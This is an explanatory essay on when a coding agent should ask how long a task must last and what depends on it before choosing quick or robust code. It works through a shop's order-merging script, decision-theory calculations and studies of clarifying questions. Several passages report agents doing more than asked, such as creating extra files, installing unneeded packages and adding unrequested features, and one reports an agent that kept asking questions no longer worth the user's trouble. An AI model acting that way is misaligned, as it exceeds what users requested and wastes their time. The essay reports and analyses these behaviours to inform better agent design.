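# Finding out how long a task must last and what depends on it before an AI chooses quick or robust work

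## What lifespan and stakes mean, and how they change the work

A coding agent is an AI system that reads files, writes code and runs commands to complete a software task. People usually tell it what the software should do, often in a sentence or two of ordinary language, but they rarely say how long the software must keep working, or what happens, and to whom, if it fails. Both facts affect what counts as good work, so an agent that lacks them has to find them out or guess. People also leave out these facts when they ask an AI for a spreadsheet or a memo, though researchers have studied the problem mostly in software.

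Suppose the owner of a small online shop asks an agent for a script that merges customer-order files. Orders come in through the shop's website, a marketplace and a phone desk, and each produces a table of orders as a plain text file. The request is underspecified, meaning it leaves out information the agent needs to do what the owner wants. The owner has not said whether the script will run once tonight or every night for the next three years.

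### The same request, built twice

If the script runs once, so that the owner can look at last month's orders before a meeting, a competent developer writes perhaps twenty lines, with the file names directly in the code and whatever libraries are already on the machine. The developer opens the three files, notices that the marketplace file has the customer column labeled "buyer", and adds a line to rename it. To test the script, the developer checks that the row counts add up and the total is about right. If it crashes, the developer is there to fix it. Nobody writes documentation, because nobody will open the file again.

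Three years of nightly runs is about 1,100 runs, nearly all with nobody watching. Over that time the marketplace will probably rename a column, an export will fail and leave an empty file, somebody at the phone desk will type a date the wrong way round, and the same order will turn up in two files. So the developer has the script check each file for the expected columns, readable dates and a plausible number of rows before merging it. If a check fails, a sensible response is to stop, leave yesterday's merged file alone and email someone, since an incomplete table is worse than an old one. Running the script twice in one night must not double the orders. The developer also keeps a few small sample files with known right answers and reruns the script on them after every change. The column names for each sales channel go in one place, so that adding a fourth channel takes one edit. A short note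 explains where the script runs, what it assumes and what to do when it stops, because the person reading it in year three may not have written it. Each dependency, meaning other people's code that the script relies on, must be kept up to date, so the developer picks few and records their versions.

Quick and robust code sometimes differ by a single line. The opening chapter of *Software Engineering at Google* uses the example of a hash-based set, which stores items without guaranteeing the order in which they come out. According to the chapter, code can rely on that order if it is short-lived and nothing underneath it changes, but not if nobody knows how long the code will live. The merging script might use such a set to drop duplicate orders. How the rows are sorted hardly matters tonight, but by year two the accountant may have a macro that expects the newest order on top, and a routine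 upgrade of the programming language could break it.

Frederick Brooks, who managed the development of IBM's OS/360, drew much the same distinction in *The Mythical Man-Month* (1975). He separated a program, which its author can run on the machine used to develop it, from a "programming product", which anybody can run, test, repair and extend. To turn a program into a product, a developer has to generalise the inputs, build a large bank of test cases that probe their limits, and document it thoroughly. Brooks estimated that this makes it cost at least three times as much as a debugged program with the same function. Fitting a program into a larger system, with fixed interfaces and tests alongside the other parts, multiplies the cost by another three. If the merged file feeds the shop's stock system and its accounts, the nightly script needs both kinds of work and would cost nine times as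 much as the simple debugged version.

Those multipliers are one manager's rule of thumb about human programmers, and they may be far off for a coding agent, which writes code with almost no effort. The list of what product-quality code needs has held up better. *The Mythical Man-Month After 20 Years* (Brooks, 1995) still described such code as "generalized, robust, tested, and documented".

The first script is quick work, which does the job now with little testing, error handling or documentation. The second is robust work, which can handle odd inputs, later changes and use by other people. An agent that delivers quick work when the shop needed robust work is under-building, and the opposite mistake is over-building.

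### Two separate facts

Lifespan is how long a piece of work must keep serving its purpose, including any later changes to it. Google's engineers estimate that reasonable lifespans for code vary by a factor of about 100,000, roughly the difference between an hour and eleven years. Time doesn't affect the shortest-lived code, and nobody should abandon a one-time script in order to upgrade the operating system it runs on. Over a decade or more, most of what a program depends on will probably change. Somewhere in between, a project has to start responding to outside changes. The first big upgrade is hardest when nobody planned for one, because hidden assumptions have accumulated, the team has little practice at upgrading, and several years of changes arrive together.

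Stakes are how bad it is if the work fails, and for whom. In *Not all AI-assisted programming is vibe coding (but vibe coding rocks)*, the developer Simon Willison (2025) tells beginners to consider whether a bug could lose somebody money, damage their reputation or do worse, whether the code handles passwords or private data, whether it could run up charges on a paid service or burden other people's sites, and whether anyone else will use it. It matters who is harmed because they may not have agreed to the risk. A shop owner can accept the risk of a slightly wrong sales total, but a customer whose parcel never ships had no say in the decision.

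Long-lived work is often high-stakes work too, which makes it easy to run the two together. They come apart readily enough:

| | Low stakes | High stakes |
|---|---|---|
| **Short lifespan** | Merging last month's order files once, to look at the totals | A one-off script that deletes live customer records |
| **Long lifespan** | A hobby tool for logging bike rides, in use for years | The nightly merge from which the warehouse ships parcels |

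The deletion script needs no tidy structure or manual, since nobody will extend it, but it does need a backup, a trial run that lists the records it would delete, and preferably a review by someone else. The bike-ride log doesn't need elaborate checks, since a crash would only irritate its owner for an evening, but it is worth some trouble to write code that the owner can still read and change in four years. A long lifespan therefore calls for code that is easy to maintain, while high stakes call for safeguards against mistakes. An agent that asked only whether the deletion script was throwaway would correctly be told yes, and could then skip the safeguards and do real damage.

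Developers seem to sort jobs along similar lines when they decide what to hand to an agent. Huang, Reyna and colleagues (2025), in *Professional Software Developers Don't Vibe, They Control*, surveyed 99 experienced developers between August and October 2025. Twelve called prototypes or small projects suitable for agents, and none called them unsuitable. Eight called high-stakes or privacy-sensitive tasks unsuitable, and none called them suitable. The counts are small because respondents volunteered these categories in open answers. They reflect trust in the agents of 2025, which were much weaker than today's, and don't show how much testing or documentation anyone wanted for a given job.

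The distinction also applies to work that isn't code. If a manager asks for half a page on a supplier's contract before a phone call, a plain summary is enough for the call. But if a colleague finds the page eight months later and treats it as the record of what the two firms agreed, that colleague needs the date, the clause numbers and a line on what the summary leaves out. The same problem arises when somebody types an exchange rate into a spreadsheet for one meeting and the file becomes the basis for next year's budget. Labelled inputs, cross-checks and notes are fairly direct counterparts here to Brooks's ingredients, but there is no reason to think his cost ratios also carry over.

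### Older names for the choice

Software engineers have argued since at least the 1970s about building things to throw away. Brooks took the model from chemical engineering, where engineers test a desalting process in a 10,000-gallon-a-day plant before using it in a 2,000,000-gallon-a-day water system. He argued that the first version of a new software system would be barely usable, so "plan to throw one away; you will, anyhow". He retracted this in the 1995 edition, in a passage quoted in C2 Wiki's *Plan To Throw One Away*. He called the advice too simplistic, chiefly because it assumed the "waterfall" model, in which a team specifies, builds and tests a whole system in sequence.

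Lichter (1995), in *Rapid Prototyping as a Structured Methodology*, describes three kinds of prototyping from a scheme Christiane Floyd published in 1984. Exploratory prototypes help people work out what they want when the problem is unclear, and experimental ones test whether a technical solution is adequate. Evolutionary prototyping continues while the system is in use and adapts it as the organisation changes. Lichter also considers what happens to the prototype. Some teams treat it as a specification and throw it away, while others enhance it until it becomes the finished system. According to the textbook extract in DePaul University's *Prototyping to Throw Away*, the second route needs planning from the beginning. Teams did not always choose it on purpose. EDP Analyzer's *Developing Systems by Prototyping* (1981) noted that the first working version of a program often became the final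 one.

In *Operational prototyping*, Davis (1992) proposed doing both at once by layering a rapid prototype over a solid base that evolves, and applied the method to a prototype terminal for ocean surveillance. The shop could do the same, with careful code for reading and checking the order files and a disposable report on top. One piece of work can therefore contain parts with different lifespans, so a single answer about "the script" may not be enough for the agent to decide what to build.

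Tonight's merge is throwaway work in a simpler sense than a prototype, which is meant to teach its builders something. The owner only wants the merged table and intends to discard the merge after a short use.

"Technical debt" is a second old idea that people often use loosely. The programmer Ward Cunningham introduced the comparison in a 1992 report on WyCASH+, a program for managing portfolios of short-term securities. The lightly revised text, Cunningham (2023), compares shipping first-time code to going into debt. A little debt speeds development if the team repays it promptly with a rewrite, and every minute programmers spend on code that is not quite right for the task counts as interest. In *Ward Explains Debt Metaphor*, Cunningham says the debt was the gap between the program and what the team had since learned about the problem, and that paying it off depended on code clean enough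 to rework. He rejects many readers' interpretation of the metaphor as a licence to write badly now and tidy up later.

Crude code creates extra work only while someone keeps working on it. A crude script that its owner deletes tomorrow never creates any, which is a large part of why quick work can be rational. But if the same script runs nightly and is patched every few months, it creates extra work for years.

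The newest of these terms is "vibe coding". Andrej Karpathy, an AI researcher, coined it in a February 2025 post, which Willison quotes in full. Karpathy described accepting every change the AI proposed, no longer reading the code, pasting error messages back in without comment, and asking for random changes when a bug would not go away. He limited his endorsement, calling the practice "not too bad for throwaway weekend projects". Willison complained that within weeks people were using the term for any programming with AI help. He uses it only for building software with a language model without reviewing the code.

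In that stricter sense, vibe coding describes how closely a person reviews the work, not how the agent built it. A developer can read every line of a twenty-line throwaway script or accept a large application, complete with tests, without reading it. People confuse the two because skipping review does the least harm in low-stakes, short-lived projects.

### Why people leave it out

Requesters often leave out how long the work must last and what depends on it because they take both for granted. The shop owner is thinking about tomorrow's meeting, so it doesn't occur to them to say "just for tonight," just as it doesn't occur to them to say which language to reply in. An owner may also assume, without saying so, that anything affecting orders will be reliable.

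Waseem, Ahmad and colleagues (2025) report in *Vibe Coding in Practice* on building early product versions with AI tools. When they started from a short general description, the tools wrote requirements that looked polished but often lacked non-functional requirements, which cover how well software works rather than what it does. The tools most often left out security, performance, reliability and ease of later change, and ignored them until somebody spelled them out. They also added "fancy" features that no one had requested. Eight of the 13 developers whom Huang and colleagues observed at work likewise said that agents might do more than asked, such as creating extra files or installing unneeded packages. Leaving requirements unstated therefore doesn't reliably produce either quick or robust work, and an agent can add too much and leave out something important in the same job. Waseem and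 colleagues were reporting their own experience, so this is evidence that it happens, but not of how often. Lifespan and stakes determine which non-functional requirements matter, but are not such requirements themselves.

In other cases the requester has not decided how long the work must last. Brooks, drawing on a colleague named Cosgrove, observed that both a user's need and the user's perception of it change as programmers build the program and people try it. The shop owner may not know whether the merged table will be useful enough to want every night, in which case an agent that presses for a lifespan will only get a guess.

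Some people do not know that a task's lifespan and stakes matter. Cito and Bork (2025) argue in *Lost in Code Generation* that engineers who built traditional prototypes generally knew which corners they were cutting, such as putting off data checks or not dealing with security. Now that AI has made software so easy to produce, they say, many people who build it by prompting do not know what they have left out, and assume that a program is correct if it runs. They illustrate this with public anecdotes but did not measure it. Their argument fits an earlier study described in *Vibe Coding in Practice* (Fawzy, Tahir and Blincoe, 2025), in which people without programming training could produce basic programs with AI tools but struggled to express their intent in prompts and to tell whether the code was right. A shop owner who has never thought about columns being renamed cannot tell the AI that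 the script should keep working when one is.

### Quick work as a sound choice

Robust work is not always better. Cunningham, who introduced the debt metaphor for software, thought borrowing was a good idea. Google's engineers maintain software they expect to last for decades, but they write that an early-stage startup may rightly put immediate goals first, because it might not survive long enough to gain from work whose benefits come slowly. Willison had published more than 80 vibe-coded experiments by March 2025, and he recommends vibe coding to other experienced programmers as a way to learn what the models can do. Despite their complaints about vibe coding, Waseem and colleagues consider it a good fit for internal tools, mock-ups, proofs of concept and experimental features.

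So the agent's task is to learn what the user intends and build that. If the shop owner wants twenty lines for one evening, a package with a test suite, a configuration system and a manual is a poor answer, even if it is well made, because the owner has to wait for it and then find the useful part. Google's engineers ask people to be explicit about work they put off, and an agent can meet that standard in one sentence by mentioning that the script will fail if a column changes. The owner can then decide whether to ask for a more robust version, instead of the agent making that decision by building one unasked.

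It is hard to tell an owner who has considered lifespan and stakes and wants something quick from one who has never thought about them, because both are likely to type the same request.

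## When it is worth finding out: the costs and odds in numbers

The owner of the online shop has asked in one line for a script to merge order files. The agent can write a quick version, write a robust one, or first ask how long the script must last. The best choice depends on four quantities. p is the chance that the script must last. U is how much worse off people end up if the agent under-builds. O is the burden of over-building, mostly the owner's extra waiting and reading. c is the burden of a question, since the owner has to notice it, think and reply.

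### The rule and the script

If the agent guesses "quick", it loses U when the script has to last, an average loss of pU. If it guesses "robust", it loses O when the owner only wanted the script for tonight, an average loss of (1 − p)O. An agent that has to guess should choose the option with the smaller average loss, which is min(pU, (1 − p)O).

An agent that asks and gets a reliable answer builds the right version either way and loses only c. The answer is therefore worth min(pU, (1 − p)O), and asking gains that amount minus c. Decision theorists call the answer's worth the value of information, which is the expected improvement in a decision from knowing the answer.

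Suppose U is 240 minutes, O is 20 and c is 2. U might be the half day somebody spends finding the fault, repairing the data and rewriting an unfamiliar script after the marketplace renames a column in the second year. These figures are illustrative, and real ones could be very different. All amounts in the table are in minutes.

| Chance the script must last | Quick loses | Robust loses | Better guess | Worth of a reliable answer |
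|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2.4 | 19.8 | Quick | 2.4 |
| 5% | 12 | 19 | Quick | 12 |
| 7.7% | 18.5 | 18.5 | Either | 18.5 |
| 10% | 24 | 18 | Robust | 18 |
| 25% | 60 | 15 | Robust | 15 |
| 50% | 120 | 10 | Robust | 10 |
| 90% | 216 | 2 | Robust | 2 |

At p = 10%, an agent that can't ask should build the robust version, even though the owner will probably throw it away. A reliable answer would save 18 minutes and take 2 minutes to get.

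Finding out how long the script must last is worth the most when quick and robust work have the same average loss. Setting pU equal to (1 − p)O gives p = O/(O + U), which here is 20/260, or about 8%. The agent is least certain how long the script will last when p is 50%, but the answer is worth less there because robust work is already the better choice, losing 10 minutes on average compared with 120 for quick work.

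Asking is worthwhile when p is between c/U and 1 − c/O. For a two-minute question, that range is about 1% to 90%. If the owner is away and waiting for a reply raises c to 15, the range narrows to about 6% to 25%. The agent should skip the question and write the quick script if p is below the range, or the robust one if p is above it.

Asking is much less useful when robust work takes little extra effort. Suppose the agent writes the extra checks in seconds and keeps them out of the owner's way, so that O falls to 3. Then an answer can save at most about 3 minutes, whatever the odds. A two-minute question could gain at most about one minute, and a fifteen-minute question would always take more time than it saved.

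All this assumes that the owner's answer is right. Suppose half the owners whose work will last call it throwaway, and no one makes the opposite mistake. Out of 100 requests at p = 10%, ten scripts will last. Five of their owners say so and get robust work. The other 95 owners say "throwaway", and if the agent believes them all, it under-builds five times and loses 1,200 minutes, or 12 per request. Building robustly for everyone would have lost 18 per request, so the answer is now worth 6 minutes, down from 18.

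The range of p in which asking is worthwhile shrinks even more. Once p passes about 14%, the agent does better to build robustly even when the owner says "throwaway", so asking can't change its choice. A two-minute question is worthwhile only between about 2% and 13%, a narrower range than for a 15-minute question with perfect answers. An answer of "not sure" does much less harm than a confident wrong answer. If a fifth of owners replied "not sure" and the rest were right, the answer would still be worth about 14 minutes at p = 10%.

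The stakes mainly affect U. Suppose p is 5%, and there is a one in ten chance that the warehouse would ship parcels from the merged file, which would raise U to 2,400. The average U is then 456. Quick work loses about 23 minutes on average and robust work loses 19, so robust work is the better guess. If the agent found out the stakes, it could switch to the quick script in nine cases out of ten, and its average loss would fall to about 13 minutes. Asking about stakes is therefore worth about 6 minutes here, and asking about lifespan is worth 19. For a one-off script that deletes customer records, asking about stakes is worth more than asking about lifespan. The harm can happen tonight, so p should stand for the chance that the records are live.

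### From email software to language models

*Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right*, a 2026 paper on when agents should ask questions during long tasks, traces this reasoning back to Lindley in 1956 and Howard in 1966. Lindley measured how much an experiment reduces uncertainty, while Howard measured how much information improves a decision. For a yes-or-no fact, Lindley's measure is highest at a probability of 50% and much lower at 8%, but the answer about the shop's script is worth more at 8% (over 18 minutes) than at 50% (10 minutes).

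*Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (Horvitz, 1999) used expected costs and benefits to decide when office software should ask its user a question. Horvitz's program, LookOut, ran on top of Microsoft's email and calendar software. When the user opened a message, a text classifier trained on about 1,000 emails estimated the probability that the user wanted to schedule something. LookOut then did nothing, asked the user, or opened the calendar and filled in an appointment.

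Horvitz assigned a value to each of these responses for a user who wanted the service and for one who didn't. The average value of each response is a straight line when plotted against the probability that the user wants the service. Asking annoys an uninterested user less than an unwanted appointment does, but when the user does want an appointment, asking is a little worse than just making it. So there are typically two thresholds. Doing nothing is best below the lower one, asking is best between them, and acting is best above the higher one. The 1% and 90% in the script example are the same kind of thresholds, with quick work in place of doing nothing and robust work in place of acting.

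Two of Horvitz's design choices also suit the shop. LookOut's users could set the values or the thresholds themselves, so the software didn't have to estimate how much an interruption bothered them. And when LookOut couldn't identify a date, it opened the relevant week instead of picking a day. The agent could similarly write the quick script plus one check that stops the run when a column is missing. If that took 5 extra minutes and cut the later damage from 240 minutes to 60, it would lose 10.5 minutes on average at p = 10%, compared with 18 for the full robust version. Asking a question would then be worth 10.5 minutes too. Horvitz collected data on when users were ready for help, but reported no comparison showing that they were better off with his thresholds.

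LookOut had one goal to guess at and a purpose-built classifier to supply the odds. Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Value of Information*, had a language model do the whole calculation, with many possible intentions and many possible questions:

1. The model gives each possible intention a probability.
2. It works out which action has the best average payoff under those probabilities.
3. It considers a small set of closed questions. For each one it predicts the possible replies, re-estimates the probabilities as if it had received each reply, and picks the best action again. The average improvement over step 2 is the question's value.
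4. It subtracts a fixed cost per question. If the best question still comes out above zero, the model asks it and starts again with the reply. Otherwise it acts.

With two intentions ("tonight only" and "for years") and one question, this is the rule for the shop.

Dong and colleagues tried it in four domains. In the first, the model had to identify one of 100 animals by asking yes-or-no questions, for a reward of 1. In the second, it had to pick one of 15 diseases, starting from real conversations between doctors and patients, for a reward of 10. In the third, flight booking, it had to predict which of three new flights a traveller would prefer, given five of the traveller's earlier choices. In the fourth, it had to shop online from requests with details such as size and colour removed. The models were GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, both far behind today's models.

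The main alternative was a confidence threshold, where the model keeps asking until it reports, say, 90% confidence in its best guess. This method ignores the stakes, which the paper illustrates with one selected pair of games. In the animal game, the threshold version kept asking until question 17, though it had the right animal by question 8, when the value-of-information version stopped. In the medical game, the threshold version stopped at question 9 with a wrong diagnosis, while the value-of-information version continued to question 13.

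Across the domains, the method matched or beat the best hand-tuned alternative in 18 of 20 conditions. On the combined animal and disease games, with GPT-4.1 and the lowest penalty per question, it scored 14.14, compared with 11.49 for the best confidence threshold. But a fixed routine of 20 questions per animal and 10 per patient scored 14.40, which makes sense when the penalty is so small.

The results are more worrying when the penalty for each question is high. In a run with Gemini across five penalty levels, the method won at the three lowest. At a penalty of 0.10 it scored 1.38, against 2.28 for a 50% confidence threshold. At 0.20 it scored −0.96, while asking nothing scored 0. So the agent kept asking questions that were no longer worth the penalty, which is the mistake the calculation should prevent. An agent that overrates its questions in this way would also interrupt the shop owner,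 taking 15 minutes each time. The method also applies the same penalty to the tenth question as to the first, though a tired user would mind the tenth more.

### How people decide

An owner will judge the agent's questions by human habits, so it would help to know whether people weigh costs and odds in roughly the same way. In *Act or Clarify?*, Tsvilodub, Mulligan and colleagues (2026) ran two experiments on people. They predicted that people would ask in proportion to "expected regret", the average loss from acting now instead of with full knowledge. This equals the value of a perfectly reliable answer.

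In the first experiment, 125 people chose replies to questions such as a bar customer's "What drinks do you have?" They could list everything, list only one kind of drink, or ask what the customer wanted. The researchers varied how sure the bartender could be of the customer's taste and whether the menu had four or eight drinks. Listing everything is like robust work because it serves every customer but takes more effort than most of them need.

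With the long menu, people asked more often when the customer's taste was uncertain. Uncertainty had no clear effect on how often they asked with the short menu, where they tended to just list everything. This is the O = 3 case, in which covering everything takes little effort, so there is little point in asking.

In their fitted model, Tsvilodub and colleagues estimated the effort of giving a full list at 0.32 for the long menu and 0.11 for the short one, on a scale where the right short answer is worth 1. They estimated the chance of misjudging the customer at 0.49 when uncertainty was high and 0.17 when it was low. The expected loss from answering without asking is the smaller of the effort and that chance. Only the long menu with high uncertainty gives a loss (0.32) clearly above the model's threshold for asking (0.18). The other three combinations give 0.17, 0.11 and 0.11. Versions of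 the model without effort or without uncertainty fitted the answers worse.

In the second experiment, 120 people rated how likely they were to act or ask after an instruction. A mistake could be minor, such as opening the wrong kitchen cabinet to get a friend a pot, or serious, such as breaking down the wrong door with a sledgehammer. Ratings for asking rose by about 20 points out of 100 when there was any doubt, but didn't rise further with more doubt. They rose by only 4 or 5 points when the possible mistake was more serious.

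People therefore responded to stakes in the right direction, though not by much. The flat response to extra doubt isn't necessarily irrational. In the cabinet example, going from two cabinets to three raises the chance of a wrong guess from 50% to 67%, and asking may well be worthwhile at both. The experiment provides little evidence about odds like 5% or 8%, where the decision about the script is closest. The researchers also never varied how much trouble it was to ask, so they did not test whether people hold back when a question is a nuisance.

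### When the user can correct the result

The agent's choice usually isn't final, because the owner can look at the script and ask for changes, but both the rule and the method of Dong and colleagues treat it as final. In *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning*, Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues (2026) built a system called REVOIR that allows for later corrections. REVOIR estimates how well things would go if it asked, got an answer and then acted, and how well they would go if it acted now, perhaps received a correction, and tried again. It compares the two after subtracting the burden each message places on the user.

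The researchers tested this on ambiguous factual questions, with a language model playing the user. The agent's first answer was final in one version, and the simulated user could correct it in the other. A small model, Llama 3.1 8B, ran under several limits on how many words the user would read and write without penalty. Under the loosest limit, REVOIR asked 5.57 questions per conversation when its answer was final and 2.58 when the user could correct it. Under the tightest limit, it asked 1.94 when its answer was final and 1.00 when the user could correct it. The answers were slightly better with corrections. Allowing corrections reduced the user's total effort, measured as questions plus corrections, from 5.57 to 3.85 under the loosest limit but raised it from 1.94 to 2.24 under the tightest.

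A variant that aimed only to reduce its uncertainty asked about as many questions under the loosest limit (8.53) as before (9.06). In a second test, on household cooking tasks with hidden preferences, REVOIR satisfied 56–59% of the preferences. A model that other researchers had trained to ask questions satisfied 44% and asked about five times as many questions as REVOIR.

One result that seems awkward for the rule fits it fairly well. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, allowed to reason but not to ask anything, beat all the interactive methods on the factual questions. Asked who played Santa in a film, it listed the actors from four versions. The scoring didn't penalise the extra names, so O, the loss from over-answering, was near zero and asking first had no loss to prevent.

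In the shop example, corrections mainly reduce U. If the owner immediately replies "no, this has to run every night" and the rebuild takes 10 minutes, U falls from 240 to 10. At p = 10%, the quick script then loses one minute on average, so a two-minute question isn't worth asking.

But that depends on the owner seeing the problem. A wrong answer about Santa looks wrong to the person who asked, but a quick script that should have been robust produces the right table tonight, and the owner sees nothing to correct until a column changes in year two. Over-building is much easier to spot on delivery. A one-line warning about which changes would break the script helps only if the owner reads it and replies with the missing fact.

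People often don't give an agent the fact it needs to correct a mistake. In *From Questions to Decisions* (Tang, Fan and colleagues, 2026), 19 people acted as managers of jobs such as delivery routes and staff schedules, while an agent made the plan. Each person had facts that the agent lacked. After a wrong plan, 43% of their replies left out the fact that would have corrected it, compared with only 7% for a simulated user with ordinary instructions. REVOIR's simulated user may also reject too many answers. Human judges reviewed 18 answers it had rejected and agreed with only eight of the rejections, so it sometimes corrected answers that a person would have accepted.

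If four owners in ten failed to supply the missing fact, the average U in the shop would be about 100 minutes instead of 10. At p = 10%, a reliable answer would be worth about 10 minutes, so the two-minute question would again be worth asking. This calculation is rough, because even a bare "that's wrong" prompts an agent to look again. In the experiment by Tang and colleagues, with human participants, the share of unworkable plans fell from 33% to about 8% after revisions. But those participants could see when a plan failed, and the shop owner can't yet see that the script will fail.

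### Where the numbers would come from

The worked example gave p, U and O, but a real agent has to estimate them, which is harder than the arithmetic. In *Calibrate-Then-Act*, Ding, Tomlin and Durrett (2026) gave a small model, Qwen3-8B, a puzzle in which one of three boxes holds a prize and each look inside a box shrinks the prize. When the model was told the odds for each box and allowed to reason, it followed the best possible strategy 94% of the time, compared with 23% without the odds. The gap is at least partly due to missing information, since nobody can play optimally without knowing the odds, but the 94% result shows that even a small model can apply a rule of this kind once it has p.

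Getting p from the model is harder. When Ding and colleagues asked the same model how confident it was of answering factual questions correctly, its stated confidence was off by 62 percentage points on average. They cut the error to 3 points by adjusting the model's stated confidence using questions with known answers. To do the same for lifespan, a developer would need a record of which past scripts people kept. Training by trial and error didn't remove the problem. On a task about reading data files, a model trained on the final reward always ran a check before its first attempt, whatever the relative cost of checks and attempts.

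Models also have trouble telling which facts matter. Tang and colleagues paired each fact that would change the best plan with a similar one that wouldn't, such as the same kind of deadline for a different driver. Three of the four models they tested asked questions regularly, and those three uncovered 39–52% of the facts that mattered and 32–41% of the ones that didn't. The strongest, GPT-6.1 Sol, still began with an unworkable plan on 58% of tasks. These models are much newer than those in Dong and colleagues' work, so progress alone hasn't removed the weakness. For the shop, this suggests that an agent might ask about file encodings but never ask how long the script must run.

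An agent with no idea of p could plan for the worst case. Tang and colleagues score each missing fact by the largest loss that the safest plan can still suffer while the fact is unknown. In the shop, the robust script can lose at most 20 minutes and the quick one 240. The agent would therefore ask whenever asking takes less than 20 minutes, and otherwise write the robust script. This avoids the 240-minute loss, but at p = 1% the robust script loses 19.8 minutes on average, compared with 2.4 for the quick one.

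Rough estimates are often good enough when asking takes little time. Suppose the agent puts U at 60 when it is really 240. If a question takes two minutes, the agent will still ask at any p between about 3% and 90%. If a question takes 15 minutes, the same error is serious, because the agent will conclude that asking is never worthwhile. Precision matters most when the owner is hard to reach, which is also when the agent has the least chance to check its assumptions.

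None of these studies used lifespan as the unknown. The agents and people in them had to identify an animal, a disease, a traveller's taste, the right cabinet or a driver's deadline. The answer already existed, and often the person they could ask knew it. How long a script will last is partly a forecast, and the owner's forecast may be poor. The researchers also set the payoffs in most of the tasks, such as 1 for an animal and 10 for a diagnosis. The experiments therefore give decent support to weighing odds against costs before asking, but they don't show that a model would come up with anything near 240 minutes for a merging script that somebody still needs in three years.

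## The case for asking before starting

One reason to ask first is that the owner usually knows much more than the agent, which has little information for estimating the odds and the damage. An agent merging last month's three order files can't tell from them whether the table is for tomorrow's meeting or for the warehouse, but the owner can answer that in a few words.

The start of a job is also a good time to ask, because the owner is at the keyboard thinking about orders and nothing depends on the script yet. A twenty-line script is easy to rewrite later, but it may be impossible to recover data that the first version discarded. For example, if the quick version doesn't record which sales channel each order came from and somebody then deletes the original files, that information is lost.

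Late changes seem to stay difficult even when an agent writes the code. *Disposable Implementations* (2026), a paper on regenerating software instead of maintaining it, cites an informal experiment by Edwards-Alexander, who tidied the structure of a 17,000-line file of agent-written code. The same later change then took 83% fewer input tokens (the chunks of text a model reads) than it did in the untidied file. In *Benchmarking Coding Agents under Evolving Requirements* (2026), agents worked on software while the requirements kept growing. When their work failed the checks at some stage, they received feedback and could revise it twice, but they got everything right only 15.4% of the time.

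Neither result involves a change of lifespan, and the first comes from a single file. Regeneration could also weaken the argument, because an early mistake matters less if an agent can rebuild the script in minutes from a good specification. But keeping such a specification complete and current could take as much work as maintaining the code, as *Disposable Implementations* points out, and the shop owner has written only one line.

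### OpenAI's instructions and advice

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), which sets out how the company wants its models to behave, covers this choice fairly directly. When the preferred trade-off "between side effects, cost, speed, and quality" is unclear, the assistant should clarify it if practical when agreeing the scope of the job. If doubt remains, it should make reasonable assumptions that would be acceptable across the plausible cases and avoid significant risks the user hasn't approved.

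That wording dates from October 2025. OpenAI revised the document again in December 2025 and August 2026. The changes described in its *Model Release Notes* don't affect the passage, but both revisions also included small edits that the notes don't list.

Choosing between quick and robust work means trading speed against quality, so the passage applies to the shop, but OpenAI's own examples are mainly about spending money and deleting email. In one, a user asks for a business trip to London, and the assistant replies with its assumptions (nonstop flights, a $4,000 limit, everything booked within 24 hours) and asks for a single confirmation before it starts. A coding agent could likewise state how long it assumes the code must last and ask the user to confirm.

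The *Model Spec* also limits when the assistant should ask. The assistant should assume that users want roughly what an average, reasonable person would want, and avoid "unnecessary or trivial clarifying questions". OpenAI warns that asking people to confirm too many small things could train them to approve everything automatically. The model has to judge whether a question about how long the work must last is trivial, and the answer ought to depend on what might go wrong.

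OpenAI's *Best practices* for Codex, its coding agent, recommends that someone with only a rough idea ask Codex to interview them, challenge their assumptions and make the idea concrete before it writes any code. In Plan mode, Codex gathers context and asks clarifying questions before building. For ordinary prompts, the guide suggests stating the goal, the relevant context, the constraints and what must be true when the work is done. A user could mention under "constraints" that the code must run every night for three years, but nothing on the list prompts them to think of it.

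The weakness of this advice is that the user has to start the interview. OpenAI recommends planning for tasks that are complex, ambiguous or hard to describe, and merging three files doesn't seem to be any of those. An owner who has never considered that the marketplace might rename a column has no reason to switch on Plan mode. Asking first can help that owner only if the agent raises the matter itself.

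### Asking for facts instead of a quality level

"Do you want production quality?" is a bad question because it mentions the benefit of robust work but not the extra time it takes, so nearly everybody will say yes. It also uses a developer's term, which the shop owner may take to mean only that the script works. If every owner says yes, the agent builds the robust version for all of them. With the figures used earlier and a 10% chance that the script must last, the agent loses 18 minutes on average, the same as it would have lost without asking, plus two minutes for the question.

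Asking "Is this just a quick script?" biases owners the other way, toward quick work, and wastes more time. If every owner agrees and the agent believes them, it under-builds for the one in ten who needed something lasting. The average loss rises to 24 minutes, again plus two minutes for asking the question.

It is better to ask about facts the owner can report without knowing anything about software:

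- Who will run this? If the owner runs it by hand, somebody will see it crash. If a scheduler runs it at 3 a.m., nobody will.
- Until when? "Until we change shop systems in March" calls for much less than "from now on".
- What happens if it's wrong? A wrong total in a meeting is embarrassing, while a wrong address sends a parcel to a stranger.
- Who will change it? If the answer is a future employee, the code needs clear names and a short note.

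The agent's job is then to turn those facts into checks, tests and documentation, which it is much better placed to do than the owner.

An assistant can easily ask about failure without asking about the stakes. In *Curiosity by Design*, Darji and Lutellier (2025) trained a small model to ask programmers about vague requests. In their worked example, a programmer wants code to fetch user data from an online service, and the assistant asks what should happen if the call fails, suggesting an error message or an exception. To answer, the programmer has to design the error handling. To learn the stakes, the assistant would need to ask what goes wrong, and for whom, if the data doesn't arrive. The programmer answers only a separate question about which fields to return, and the assistant picks its own way of handling failure.

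For the order-merging script, the agent can learn most of what it needs to know by asking one closed question, "What will happen to the merged file?" The agent offers five answers, each of which calls for different work.

| The owner's answer | What the agent delivers |
|---|---|
| I'll look at it once | About twenty lines with the file names in the code, a check that the rows add up, and a sentence on what would break it |
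| I'll run this again now and then and check the result | The same merge, reading whatever files are in a folder, with a plain message if a column is missing and three lines on how to run it |
| It will run by itself and others will use the file | The full three-year version, with its checks, tests, email alert and maintenance note |
| Just once, but we'll ship or pay from it | Short code and no manual, but a comparison with each channel's own totals, a list of possible duplicates, and a pause for the owner's approval before anything reaches the warehouse |
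| I don't know yet | The short script, plus a stop if a column is missing, a column recording the sales channel, and a copy of the original files |

The fourth answer covers short-lived work with high stakes, which a choice between only "once" and "every night" would leave out. The last answer gives the agent something sensible to build for an owner who hasn't decided. Saving the originals and the sales channel takes almost no effort tonight and lets a later version start from complete data.

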